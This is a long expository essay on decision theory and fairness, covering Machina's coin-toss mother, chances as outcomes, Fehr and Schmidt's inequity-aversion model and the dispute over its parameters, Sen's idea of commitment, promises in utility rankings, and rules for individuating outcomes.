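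Suppose the utility is 1 whichever child gets the treat. The toss then has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving the treat to Ann. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it", the mother can't strictly prefer the toss to both alternatives under any utility function, because the average of two numbers is never higher than both.

Her preference also violates the sure-thing principle:

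| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets it | Ann gets it |
| Toss the coin | Ann gets it | Ben gets it |

Both options have the same result on heads, so the mother should compare them by what happens on tails. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, so she should be indifferent between the options.

The obvious repair is to count the way a child gets the treat as part of the outcome, as in Sen's comprehensive outcomes. Let "Ann gets it fairly" be worth 1 and "Ann gets it by favour" 0.8, with the same numbers for Ben. The toss is then worth 1 and giving the treat to Ann is worth 0.8. The options no longer have the same result on heads, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply.

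The principle is vacuous here, but the numbers still affect what the mother should do. Suppose she might drop the treat while looking for a coin, in which case nobody gets it and the utility is 0. If the chance of dropping it is 10 per cent, she should still toss, since 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.8. If the chance is 30 per cent, she should give the treat to Ann or Ben straight away.

Suppose Ann wins the coin toss in Machina's story. Ben complains, reminding his mother that she preferred a toss to giving Ann the treat, and asks her to toss again. If the outcomes were only "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it", and her preferences hadn't changed, she would have to agree. The same would be true after every later toss, so neither child would ever get the treat.

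With the finer outcomes, she can refuse a second toss. Ann has won a fair toss, so giving her the treat is now worth 1. A second toss can't be worth more than that, and it is probably worth less, because it takes away something Ann won fairly. If this unfairness lowers the value by 0.3 whoever wins, the second toss is worth 0.7.

Machina preferred a different solution, which leaves the outcomes as they are and lets the mother's preferences depend on risks that are already past, so she can tell Ben that he had his chance. Under both solutions, she tosses the coin once and stops.

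*Social welfare functions and fairness* (Karni 1996) repairs Harsanyi's theory by including the fairness of the procedure in the description of a social state. A sum of utilities then escapes Diamond's objection and reflects the society's members' own ideas of fairness. For example, suppose that winning the treat is worth 1 to a child, losing a fair toss is worth 0.2, and losing because their mother favours the other child is worth 0. The total is 1.2 if she tosses a coin and 1 if she favours Ann. But if the children are too young to mind how she decides, the totals are equal, so she needs some reason of her own to toss the coin.

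### A lottery that nobody could hold

The hardest objection to this repair concerns the theorems behind expected utility theory, which assume that the agent has preferences over a huge range of gambles. In Savage's theory, every way of assigning outcomes to states counts as an option, even if nobody could offer it. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome called this the rectangular field assumption.

The assumption does little harm when the outcomes are bread and bananas. But if one of the mother's outcomes is "Ann gets it with no lottery held", the theory requires her to rank a lottery that has this outcome as a prize. Such a lottery is impossible, just like Jill's coin toss for "bread, with no gamble involved".

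Whether the redescribed outcome can be a prize in a gamble depends on exactly what the description says. "Ann gets it by favour" can be a prize in some gambles. Suppose that a grandmother who favours Ann will hand out the treat if her train runs, and an uncle who favours Ben will hand it out if the train doesn't run. Ann then gets the treat by favour in one state and Ben gets it by favour in the other. But Ben had a chance, because it was uncertain whether the train would run. If the mother objects to favouritism because it leaves one child with no chance, the outcome has to be described as "Ann gets it and Ben never had a chance". No gamble could produce that outcome on heads and "Ben gets it and Ann never had a chance" on tails.

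A defender might say that people can have preferences about things that could never happen. That is plausible for things that only the laws of nature rule out, such as a holiday on the sun, but it is hard to see what it would mean to prefer one contradiction to another.

The mother's utilities of 1 and 0.8 still describe her preferences correctly, whether or not the impossible lotteries make sense. We can measure the 0.8 with a gamble she could really face, since it only means that she is indifferent between favouring Ann and holding a fair toss with a 20 per cent chance of dropping the treat. The objection does weaken the general argument that anyone who obeys the axioms must have such utilities, because the proof uses the impossible lotteries.

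Broome saw the theory of Bolker and Jeffrey as a solution, and in 1990 he proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem within it. In that theory, the mother only has to rank propositions such as "Ann or Ben gets the treat, with no lottery held", which she might learn is true if her husband gave the treat away while she was out. She would value this news at 0.8, because she values Ann getting the treat without a lottery at 0.8, and Ben getting it without a lottery at the same amount. However, Mongin and Baccelli showed that the theory needs propositions that can be divided endlessly, and that it may not determine a unique set of probabilities for the agent.

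### Chances as part of the outcome

In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) build on Jeffrey's theory and make chances part of the outcome. They reject what they call chance neutrality, the view that once we know whether something happened, it no longer matters how likely it was.

They give the example of Bob, whose father has a spare watch. Bob doesn't want it, but he is outraged when his father decides to give it to Bob's sibling. His father tosses a coin for it instead, and Bob is satisfied. Because Bob has no use for a watch, he can't value his chance of winning it as a means of getting it.

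Stefánsson and Bradley argue that having the chance is part of being treated fairly, so Bob's father couldn't treat him fairly without giving him the chance. This is their answer to the objection that Bob wants fair treatment and the chance is only a means to it. They also think that separating "no watch and fair treatment" from "no watch and unfair treatment" saves chance neutrality in name only. The first outcome is fair because Bob had a chance, so describing it as fair already includes the chance.

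Their main result explains why the mother's preference looks irrational in the standard theory. Jeffrey's averaging rule gives the value of the toss:

V(toss) = ½ × V(Ann gets it after a toss) + ½ × V(Ben gets it after a toss).

The halves come from the Principal Principle, the philosopher David Lewis's rule that someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information, should be exactly that confident that it will happen. Chance neutrality implies that "Ann gets it after a toss" is worth the same as "Ann gets it". Together, the two principles imply that a lottery is always worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances, which rules out the mother's preference. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that rationality requires the Principal Principle but permits preferences like hers, so it can't also require chance neutrality.

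Their theory also avoids impossible lotteries. It assigns chances only to plain facts, such as which child gets the treat, and a complete outcome consists of these facts together with their chances. The theory therefore has no proposition that gives a 50 per cent chance to "Ann gets it with no lottery held", and the mother never has to rank one.

Stefánsson and Bradley call this a principled form of redescription that doesn't make decision theory trivial, but that seems too optimistic. If every prize comes with a full list of the chances, two different lotteries never share an outcome. We can then choose values to fit any ranking of coins with different biases, even one that puts a 70–30 coin above both a fair coin and an 80–20 coin. The theory still constrains how much the mother values her situation when she isn't sure which lottery took place. If she thinks it equally likely that her husband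 tossed a coin and that he simply favoured Ann, her situation is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9 to her.

To say more about biased coins, we need an assumption about how the value of a chance depends on its size. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, suggests that chances may have diminishing marginal utility, as money does for most people. Suppose the mother values each child's chance at its square root. A fair coin is then worth √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41, a 70–30 coin about 1.38, and giving the treat to Ann only 1. So if the mother can't find a fair coin, she should prefer the 70–30 coin to giving Ann the treat outright. We couldn't infer this preference from the labels "fairly" and "by favour" alone.

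*Counterfactual Desirability* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) also extends Jeffrey's theory to cover what would have happened. The mother can then care directly that Ben would have got the treat if the coin had landed tails.

### A formula for inequality

Economists usually want to measure how much people care about fairness, so that they can predict what someone will do in a new situation. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a simple formula for people who dislike unequal payoffs. If player 1 gets x₁ and player 2 gets x₂, player 1's utility is

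U₁ = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

The parameter α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. With two players, only one penalty can apply at a time. With more players, she compares herself with each of the others and averages the penalties. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, because someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead by a dollar. At a β of 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player.

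They applied the formula to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Here is what a responder with an α of 1 thinks of three ways of dividing $9:

| She gets | Proposer gets | Her utility if she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $7 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| $3 | $6 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| $4 | $5 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

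Rejecting has a utility of 0, so she rejects any offer below $3, one third of the money. In general, a responder rejects any share below α ÷ (1 + 2α). A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount.

Real offers are fairly generous. In 875 offers from nine experiments, 71 per cent gave the responder between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and fewer than 4 per cent gave below 20 per cent. To match such results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. Under these assumptions, even a selfish proposer should offer a third, because 90 per cent of responders will accept it and he keeps 0.9 × ⅔ = 60 per cent of the money on average. If he offers a quarter, only 60 per cent will accept, and his average falls to 45 per cent.

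The same people can behave differently in a market. In an experiment run in four countries, nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept or reject only the highest. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt proved that their formula predicts this whatever α and β are. No proposer can prevent inequality on his own, so each tries to end up better off than the others. But selfish proposers would do the same, so the experiment isn't evidence that people dislike inequality.

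The formula fails in the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides the money and the other has no say. It predicts that dictators will give half if their β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. In one experiment, about 60 per cent of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt could allow for this by letting the dislike of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the lead, but that would make the formula more complicated and easier to fit to any result.

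### The dispute about the numbers

In *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005), the economist Avner Shaked attacked the way Fehr and Schmidt had chosen their parameters. He pointed out that we can learn very little about β from ultimatum games. If someone offers half, we learn only that her β is at least 0.5, but Fehr and Schmidt had given all these people, 40 per cent of the population, a β of 0.6.

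This choice mattered in another market game, in which one proposer faces five competing responders. Fehr and Schmidt's own theorem implies that the proposer gets everything if at least one responder has an α of 0 and the proposer's β is below ⅚. The probability that at least one responder has an α of 0 is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent. With a β of 0.6, every proposer meets the second condition, so the prediction is 83 per cent, close to the 80 per cent of responders who would accept 2 per cent of the money or less. But with a β of 0.84, which fits the ultimatum data equally well, 40 per cent of proposers fail the second condition and the prediction drops to 0.6 × 83 ≈ 50 per cent. Shaked concluded that the result of the market game had helped to determine the parameters that were supposed to explain it.

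A β of 0.84 is admittedly hard to believe. Someone with that β would give up a dollar so that a poorer player could have 20 cents, since this narrows the gap by $1.20 and 0.84 × 1.20 is slightly more than 1. This would have been a reason to choose a lower number, but that reason doesn't come from the ultimatum game.

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the model as a case study of lax standards in the field. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the parameters in three later papers about contracts:

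| Papers | Share of people | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 1999 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1999 | 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1999 | 10% | 4 | 0.6 |
| Contracts | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Contracts | 40% | 2 | 0.6 |

Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, answered the criticism before it appeared in print. They had never claimed that only one set of parameters fitted the data, and had called their original test "rather crude". They had reduced four types of people to two because the contract games were very tedious to solve with four, and had used the same two types in all three papers. They also argued that their critics' theory was emptier, because Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain the experiments by social norms that people bring into the laboratory but don't say which norm applies when, so they can always find one that fits.

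Binmore and Shaked replied that nobody had disputed their facts. This seems to be true of the β of 0.6, so the close match in the second market game is weak evidence. But Fehr and Schmidt are right that a formula with fixed parameters, unlike an unspecified norm, can fail a test, as theirs did in the dictator game.

A better test is to measure one person's α and β in one game and use them to predict what she does in another, as Fehr and Schmidt suggested in 1999. The contract experiments show why this is harder than predicting averages. In one of them, the model predicted that workers would provide an average effort of 5.4, and they provided 5.2. It did worse on the employers' bonuses, predicting an average of 6.2 when the actual average was 10.4. Many employers also sometimes paid a bonus and sometimes didn't for the same effort.

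### Fair draws in the laboratory

Fehr and Schmidt's formula leaves out how people came to have unequal amounts. Suppose two players toss a coin for $10, and one of them has an α of 1 and a β of 0.5. Winning is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her and losing is worth 0 − 10 = −10, so the toss is worth −2.5 on average. If we instead apply the formula to the average payoffs of $5 each, there is no inequality and the toss is worth 5. Economists call the first approach an ex post view of fairness, because it is based on the results, and the second an ex ante view, because it is based on the prospects beforehand.

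In *Fair Procedures* (2005), Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels tested whether a fair draw can replace a fair division. In one game, a player made a proposal that the other could accept or reject. The possible proposals sometimes included an equal division or an unbiased lottery, and the pattern of acceptances and rejections was similar with either option. In another game, a random draw selected the offer, and people accepted an unequal offer more readily if the draw had been unbiased. The ex post formula can't explain this, because the offer leaves the responder equally far behind whichever draw produced it. Treating "less, after a fair draw" and "less, after a biased draw" as different outcomes can explain it, and the experiment supports this distinction because the experimenters varied the draw themselves.

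Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, had people, called dictators, divide chances of winning a prize between themselves and a passive player. In one condition, exactly one of the two would win, which put the dictator in much the same position as Machina's mother. If she cares only about who wins the prize, every percentage point she gives away changes her expected utility by the same amount, so unless she is indifferent she should keep all the chances or give them all away. A substantial fraction of the dictators shared their chances anyway.

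In the other condition, the two draws were independent, so both players could win or both could lose. People who cared only about fair chances should have shared the same amount in both conditions, but participants shared less when one player's success meant the other's failure. Fair chances and fair results both seem to matter, so a single label such as "fairly" is probably too simple to describe what many people care about.

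*Other-Regarding Preferences and Giving Decision in a Risky Environment* reports another experiment, in which Beaud, Lefebvre and Rosaz made the recipient's income in a dictator game uncertain without changing its average, as if he had $5 or $15 on the toss of a coin instead of a certain $10. Dictators with a purely ex post view should generally change their gifts, because the possible inequalities are different, while those with a purely ex ante view should not. The experimenters found no statistical evidence of a change. This fits the ex ante view, but it also fits dictators who didn't think about the risk.

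Machina's mother refuses to toss again once the coin has landed, but many people seem to do something closer to what Ben wanted. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) studied people dividing chances between others. Suppose twenty tickets are in a draw for one prize. Alan has seven, Beth has three, and you have to divide the other ten between them. Before the draw, you might give Alan three and Beth seven, so that each has ten. But if you first learn that the winning ticket is among your ten, you might prefer to give them five each, even though, before you learned this, that split would have given Alan twelve chances out of twenty.

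The most common pattern in the experiment was to choose equal chances overall at first, then switch to the option that looked fair after learning more. People who did this may have preferences that are inconsistent over time, or they may apply a simple rule each time they choose, such as dividing equally whatever is still undecided. To find out which, Andreoni and colleagues asked people to plan for what they might learn and looked at whether they wanted to commit in advance. People differed, but the most common attitude was a consistent preference for applying simple rules.

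That makes it hard to reuse the repair that worked for the mother. She refuses a second toss because Ben has already had his chance, and we included this in her outcomes. Someone who divides the last ten tickets equally is ignoring the chance that Alan has already had, so adding it to the outcome won't explain that person's choice. We could add "I followed my rule" instead, but she may care about Alan and Beth and not about her own record of following rules.

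## Putting commitments into the ranking

People who divide the last ten tickets equally may follow their rule without wanting anything it achieves. Sen thought a good deal of moral behaviour is like this. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen was criticising the narrow theory of rational choice as a realistic description of how people deliberate. He thought the theory left out commitment, a word he used in two senses. In the weaker sense, a person acts on a commitment when she does something she expects will leave her worse off than she could have been. In the stronger sense, she isn't pursuing any goal of her own. A utility function can easily include commitment in the weaker sense, but Sen thought the stronger sense didn't fit the theory at all.

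### Sympathy and commitment

Sen contrasted commitment with sympathy, in which another person's welfare affects one's own. If hearing about torture makes you ill, that is sympathy. It is commitment if hearing about it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

He illustrated the difference with a story about two boys, here called Adam and Bill, who find a large apple and a small one. Adam tells Bill to choose, and is annoyed when Bill takes the large one. Bill asks which one Adam would have taken. Adam says the small one, and Bill replies that Adam has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Bill would be right if Adam would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because Adam would then be happier with Bill eating the large one. Adam's annoyance suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment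 to good manners, even though it would have left him worse off.

Suppose Dan promises to help his colleague Mia move flat on Saturday, and then a friend offers him a concert ticket. The concert would add 10 to his welfare and helping her would add 2. If the thought of Mia struggling alone would reduce the concert's value to 1, helping is better for him, and sympathy is enough to explain why he helps. An economist can represent this by making Dan's welfare depend partly on Mia's. If the thought would reduce the concert's value only to 6, Dan gives up 4 units of welfare by helping, so he is acting on a commitment in the weaker sense.

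Sympathy and commitment can also favour the same option. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* gives the example of a loving saint, whose commitments always coincide with what is best for her. Sen allowed for such people by requiring only that the committed act would be worse for the agent in at least one possible situation. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, distinguishes sympathy from commitment by the agent's reason instead of by the welfare she expects. On this view, Dan acts on a commitment if he helps because he promised, even if he would have hated the concert.

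In 1985 Sen separated three assumptions that economists often make together. Davis (2004), in *Identity and Commitment*, sets out the definitions, which are roughly as follows:

| Assumption | What it says | Who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | A person's welfare depends only on her own consumption | Someone who is happier when her sister is happy |
| Self-welfare goal | Her only goal is her own welfare | Someone who gives up a holiday to pay for a stranger's operation |
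| Self-goal choice | Her own goals directly guide each of her choices | Someone who holds back because other people have goals too |

Sympathy violates the assumption of self-centred welfare, and commitment in the weaker sense violates the assumption of a self-welfare goal. Only commitment in the stronger sense violates self-goal choice. Dan would show this stronger commitment if he thought Mia's move was a mistake, would be glad if it fell through, and helped her only because he had said he would.

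### Goals that are not one's own

The philosopher Philip Pettit objected in 2005 that this stronger kind of commitment makes little sense. He accepted that commitments can change a person's goals, so that Dan might come to care about Mia's move. But he couldn't see how a commitment could replace all of someone's goals and still lead to intentional action. If Dan carries boxes on purpose, he is trying to achieve something, and that is one of his goals. Pettit thought this was part of our ordinary understanding of action, and that Sen was therefore rejecting much more than a theory in economics.

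Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. He credits Gary Becker and others with broadening the idea of self-interest, but thinks they still treat rationality as the pursuit of self-interest alone. Living in a society gives people reasons to consider other people's goals.

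In an example from Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009), you are sitting by the window on a plane, enjoying the sun, when the man next to you asks you to lower the shade so he can see his computer game. You think the game is silly and a waste of his time, but you lower the shade anyway, helping him pursue his goal without making it yours.

Pettit could say that your goal was to be considerate, or to do what he reasonably asked. That is true, but if anything a person does on purpose counts as pursuing her own goal, then nobody could fail to pursue her own goals. The claim that people pursue their own goals would then be as hard to refute as definitional egoism, and about as uninformative.

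Sen seems to be right in a more demanding sense of "goal", in which someone who has a goal usually looks for other ways to achieve it. If you wanted your neighbour to enjoy his game, you might lower the shade before he asked, or lend him your charger when his battery ran low. If you were only being considerate about his request, you would probably do neither, and you might be pleased when the battery died. So accommodating someone's goal is different from adopting it.

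One way to defend Sen is to accept Pettit's point about individual goals but argue that some goals are shared. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs have a shared goal, which need not be the sum of two private goals. This helps explain cooperation, but not Sen's plane example, because you and the man next to you are not playing the game together.

### Hausman's proposal

Hausman, also writing in 2005, agreed with Sen that many things besides self-interest influence choice, but he didn't think economists needed several notions of preference to describe them. He proposed that they use only one, the total ranking, and treat commitments as one of the things that determine it. Dan's ranking puts "help Mia and miss the concert" above "break my promise and go". On this view, his welfare, his sympathy and his promise all contribute to that ranking, and economists should study how.

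This proposal also avoids confusing preference with welfare, because Dan can rank helping Mia first without being better off for it. That confusion makes definitional egoism tempting.

But the ranking alone doesn't show why Dan helps, and his reason affects what he will do next. Suppose Mia's employer pays for a removal firm. If Dan was acting from sympathy, he can simply go to the concert, but if he was acting on his promise, he should first ask her to release him from it. Hausman can explain this difference, but only by relying on the considerations behind the ranking, which are what Sen wanted economists to notice.

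His proposal also doesn't settle the dispute with Pettit. It implies that the man on the plane caused you to rank "shade down" above "shade up", but leaves open whether lowering the shade was your goal. That may not matter for utility theory, because a ranking can represent what you did whether or not you had a goal in Sen's sense. Commitment of the stronger kind therefore doesn't prevent anyone from writing down a utility function.

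### The prisoner's dilemma

Sen's main example was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect. Suppose Rosa and Iain fish the same lake, and each can keep to an agreed limit or secretly exceed it. Their profits, in thousands of pounds, are as follows, with Rosa's first:

| | Iain keeps to the limit | Iain overfishes |
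|---|---|---|
| Rosa keeps to the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Rosa overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Iain keeps to the limit, Rosa earns 5 by overfishing and 3 by keeping to it too. If he overfishes, she earns 1 by doing the same and 0 by keeping to the limit. The same is true for Iain, so two people who care only about profit will both overfish and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by both keeping to the limit.

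People often cooperate in such situations. The standard reply, which Binmore has pressed in several books, is that anyone who values cooperating has different payoffs and isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Payoffs are utilities, not profits, so they already include everything that matters to the player. Suppose Rosa would hate to take advantage of Iain, and this lowers her utility by 3 if she overfishes while he keeps to the limit. Her payoff in that case is 5 − 3 = 2, so she now prefers to keep to the limit if he does, although she still prefers to overfish if he overfishes.

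Two advantages of this reply are that it stops people from reading "rational players defect" as advice to be selfish, and that the new payoffs can be used to predict behavior. If p is the probability that Iain keeps to the limit, Rosa's expected utility is 3p if she keeps to it too and 2p + (1 − p) if she overfishes, so she should keep to it when p is above ½. If Iain sells his boat to a stranger she doesn't trust, and p falls below ½, she should start overfishing. A person who values keeping to the limit for its own sake, by 3 units whatever the other does, would keep to it even if the stranger were certain to overfish, since 0 + 3 is more than 1.

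If we accept the reply, we can no longer infer the game directly from the profits. A fisheries economist can't say that the lake is a prisoner's dilemma just because overfishing pays, since he also has to know what Rosa and Iain care about. Binmore treats the claim that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma as a tautology, so on his view cooperation can never be a counterexample to it.

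The tautology assumes that the outcomes are the same whether or not a player knows what the other has done. Suppose Rosa would overfish if she knew that Iain had kept to the limit, and also if she knew that he hadn't. By the sure-thing principle, she should overfish when she doesn't know. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested this with students playing prisoner's dilemmas for small rewards. When students knew the other player had defected, 3 per cent cooperated, and when they knew the other had cooperated, 16 per cent did, but 37 per cent cooperated when they didn't know. On that assumption about outcomes, many of these students violated the principle. A theorist can protect the principle by counting "cooperating without knowing" as a different outcome, but he can then no longer argue from the two known cases to the unknown one.

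Sen objected to the reply for a different reason. He thought Rosa and Iain might really rank the results by profit but still keep to the limit because they follow a rule. They would then earn 3 each instead of 1, so they would do better by their own preferences than if they had acted on them. The standard reply rules out this description because it changes Rosa's payoffs to match her choice as soon as she keeps to the limit.

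### Asking what we should do

In 2001, Elizabeth Anderson offered a reading of commitment that keeps the payoffs as they are. Rosa and Iain can each ask "What should I do?" or "What should we do?" If they ask the second question and look for a rule they could both follow, they compare 3 each with 1 each and keep to the limit. *Don't Explain* points out that each of them then acts against their individual preferences but not against the pair's.

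This adds to Sen's argument by explaining why cooperating could be reasonable, without inventing a dislike of taking advantage or a taste for keeping to limits. There is still a utility function, but it now belongs to the pair, which chooses between joint options that neither person could choose alone.

It also leaves Rosa earning nothing if Iain is still asking what he should do as an individual. Anderson thinks people have to settle who they are before they can say which principle of choice is rational for them, so Rosa must first decide whether she and Iain are a "we". That seems true of many families and crews, but it leaves open how sure of Iain she needs to be.

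Some Kantian philosophers go further and treat a willingness to act on universal principles as the core of a person's identity. *Identity Commitment and Morality* (2016) argues that Sen needs only the weaker claim that people can reflect on their reasons and assess them critically. That ability would explain how Rosa could question the pursuit of profit, but not what she would do instead.

### Rankings of rankings

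Sen's own solution was to give people more than one ranking. In a paper of 1974 he considered different rankings that players might have in a game like Rosa's, and in *Rational Fools* he proposed that a morality could rank the rankings themselves. Here are three that Rosa might have:

| Ranking | From best to worst |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Only she overfishes; both keep to the limit; both overfish; only she keeps to it |
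| Conditional | Both keep to the limit; only she overfishes; both overfish; only she keeps to it |
| Unconditional | Both keep to the limit; only she keeps to it; only she overfishes; both overfish |

Rosa might have the selfish ranking but think the conditional one morally better and the unconditional one best. Sen suggested that she and Iain could act as if they had one of the better rankings. If both act on the unconditional ranking, they both keep to the limit, which is also better for both by the selfish ranking they actually have. In *Conclusion*, Peacock finds a striking similarity between Sen's descriptions of acting on such an "as if" ranking and of breaking self-goal choice.

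A single ranking doesn't distinguish someone who is glad to be selfish from someone who wishes she weren't, but a ranking of rankings can. Rankings of rankings are also useful outside games. Suppose a smoker gets 10 units of pleasure from a cigarette tonight and expects to lose 30 units of welfare later. If she counts future welfare at 30 per cent of its value, the loss counts as only 9 units, so she smokes. At 50 per cent, it would count as 15 and she wouldn't. She may well think the second ranking is better than the one she acts on.

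The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy have argued that addiction can be rational for people who discount the future in this way. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* disagrees, arguing that commitments to oneself limit how much one ought to discount future welfare. Such a commitment rules out some ways of ranking the outcomes without adding anything to the outcomes themselves.

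A ranking of rankings doesn't determine which ranking the agent will act on. The smoker smokes even though she thinks another ranking is better, yet Rosa's belief that another ranking is better is supposed to make her keep to the limit. A ranking of rankings also doesn't remove the conflict in the prisoner's dilemma. If Rosa knows that Iain will keep to the limit, she can still earn 5 instead of 3 by overfishing, so her selfish ranking puts overfishing first. Sen's proposal shows why it would be good for both of them to ignore that ranking, but Rosa needs some further reason to ignore it herself.

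### Can a promise be weighed and still bind?

Even if a promise can go into the ranking, it may not belong there as one consideration among others. Dan could treat breaking his promise as a serious drawback, which a good enough concert would outweigh. Or he could rule out every option that breaks the promise and use his ranking only to choose among the rest, as in the theory that treats norms as forbidden options.

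These two methods often lead to the same choices. For any finite collection of menus that each contain at least one option compatible with the promise, we can subtract a fixed penalty from the utility of every option that breaks it. If the penalty is larger than the biggest difference in utility between any two options, ignoring the promise, then every permitted option ranks above every forbidden one. Dan then chooses the best permitted option from each menu, as he would if the forbidden ones had been removed. His options ranged from 2 to 10, so a penalty of 9 is enough.

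The methods differ when Dan has promised to be in two places on the same Saturday. If breaking a promise lowers an option's utility, he can still rank his options, and the best is to break the less serious promise. If a promise instead rules out every option that would break it, he has no options left and needs another rule.

They can also differ when there is a risk. Suppose Dan goes out for lunch before the move, despite a 1 per cent chance that he will get stuck in traffic and break his promise. If lunch is worth 1 unit to him, his utility function can't assign a penalty of more than 100 to breaking the promise, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. Suppose he would also give up a similar lunch on a free day for a 1 per cent chance of some prize. The prize must then be worth at least 100. So with any fixed penalty, he should never strictly prefer keeping the promise to breaking it for the prize. If he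 would turn the prize down without hesitation, no fixed penalty fits his choices. An infinite penalty would explain his refusal, but it would also rule out going to lunch.

Another test is whether he would break one promise to avoid breaking two. Suppose he can keep his promise to help Mia on Saturday only by missing the last train, which would make him break two equally serious promises on Sunday. If his utility function subtracts a fixed amount for each broken promise, he should let Mia down. Someone who refuses to break today's promise, whatever the effect on later ones, would help her.

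A utility function could still describe this person if it ranked breaking one promise on Saturday as worse than breaking two on Sunday. But if he would make the same choice every day for a month, the badness of breaking a promise has to more than double with each day earlier. Breaking a promise on the first of thirty days would have to be over 500 million times as bad as breaking one on the last. This utility function fits his choices, but it is a very unnatural way to describe someone who takes every promise equally seriously.

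The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1975 that a promise is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. This explains how a promise can bind without being absolute. Suppose that on a free Saturday Dan would rather go to a concert than see a doctor about his sore knee. If he has promised to help Mia that day, he might cancel for the doctor but not for the concert, because he thinks only the medical appointment is a proper excuse. If breaking the promise were equally bad in both cases, these choices would be inconsistent, since he values the concert more and it should outweigh anything the appointment outweighs.

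A defender of the ranking can count "breaking a promise for a concert" as a worse outcome than "breaking a promise for medical treatment", and many people would agree that it is. So a commitment can be part of a ranking and still bind, if the ranking depends on the kind of reason for breaking it and not just on the size of the gain. But the economist can extend this ranking to new cases only if he knows what Dan regards as an excuse.

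These tests can rule out a fixed cost, which makes the clearest predictions, but not every possible cost, because costs can vary with the date, the risk and the excuse. Where a very large cost and a removed option lead to the same choices, we can only tell them apart by how Dan decides. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* holds, following the philosopher Robert Brandom, that commitments don't compete with desires. On this view, Dan reasons "I promised, so I'll help", and saying that he wants to keep his promise only makes that step explicit. If this is right, his friend might notice that Dan turned down the ticket without asking who was playing.

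## Rules for deciding when two outcomes differ

Most people would agree that breaking a promise for a concert and breaking it for medical treatment are different outcomes. Few would agree that a Fiat share becomes a different outcome when the other share on sale is Volkswagen instead of Renault, which is what Herb needs to make his preferences transitive. Several philosophers have looked for a rule that permits sensible splits and forbids splits like Herb's. Decision theorists call such rules principles of individuation. Baccelli and Mongin discuss three of them, and Schwarz quotes a fourth, from Johan Gustafsson:

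| Philosopher | Two outcomes are different if and only if |
|---|---|
| John Broome | they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other |
| Johan Gustafsson | rationality does not require indifference between them |
| James Dreier | the agent actually prefers one to the other |
| Philip Pettit | they differ in properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid |

### Broome's rule

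Under Broome's rule, Maurice may split "home" into two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer staying at home without cowardice to staying at home with it. Filipović explains that, for Broome, this depends on whether the difference makes the outcome better or worse. If it really is cowardly to turn down mountaineering for an evening at home, the cowardice makes the evening worse, so Maurice may split the outcome. But a Fiat share is just as good whichever other share Herb could have bought, so Herb may not split that outcome, and his preferences remain circular.

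Broome also considered letting people split outcomes freely but requiring them to be indifferent between outcomes whose difference doesn't justify a preference. Herb could then list two Fiat outcomes but would have to rank them equally. He prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, so he would also have to prefer Fiat to Volkswagen. He doesn't, so his preferences are irrational under both versions.

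Gustafsson's rule and Broome's give different results when two outcomes are so unlike each other that it would be irrational to rank them at all. Suppose this is true of destroying the pyramids and losing the giant panda. Since it isn't rational to prefer either one, Broome's rule absurdly treats them as the same outcome. Gustafsson's rule still treats them as different, because rationality doesn't require indifference between them.

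The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raised a more serious difficulty, which Buchak (2009) describes in a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*. To apply Broome's rule, we need to know which preferences are rational. But we wanted decision theory to tell us that, and we can't apply decision theory until we have decided which outcomes differ.

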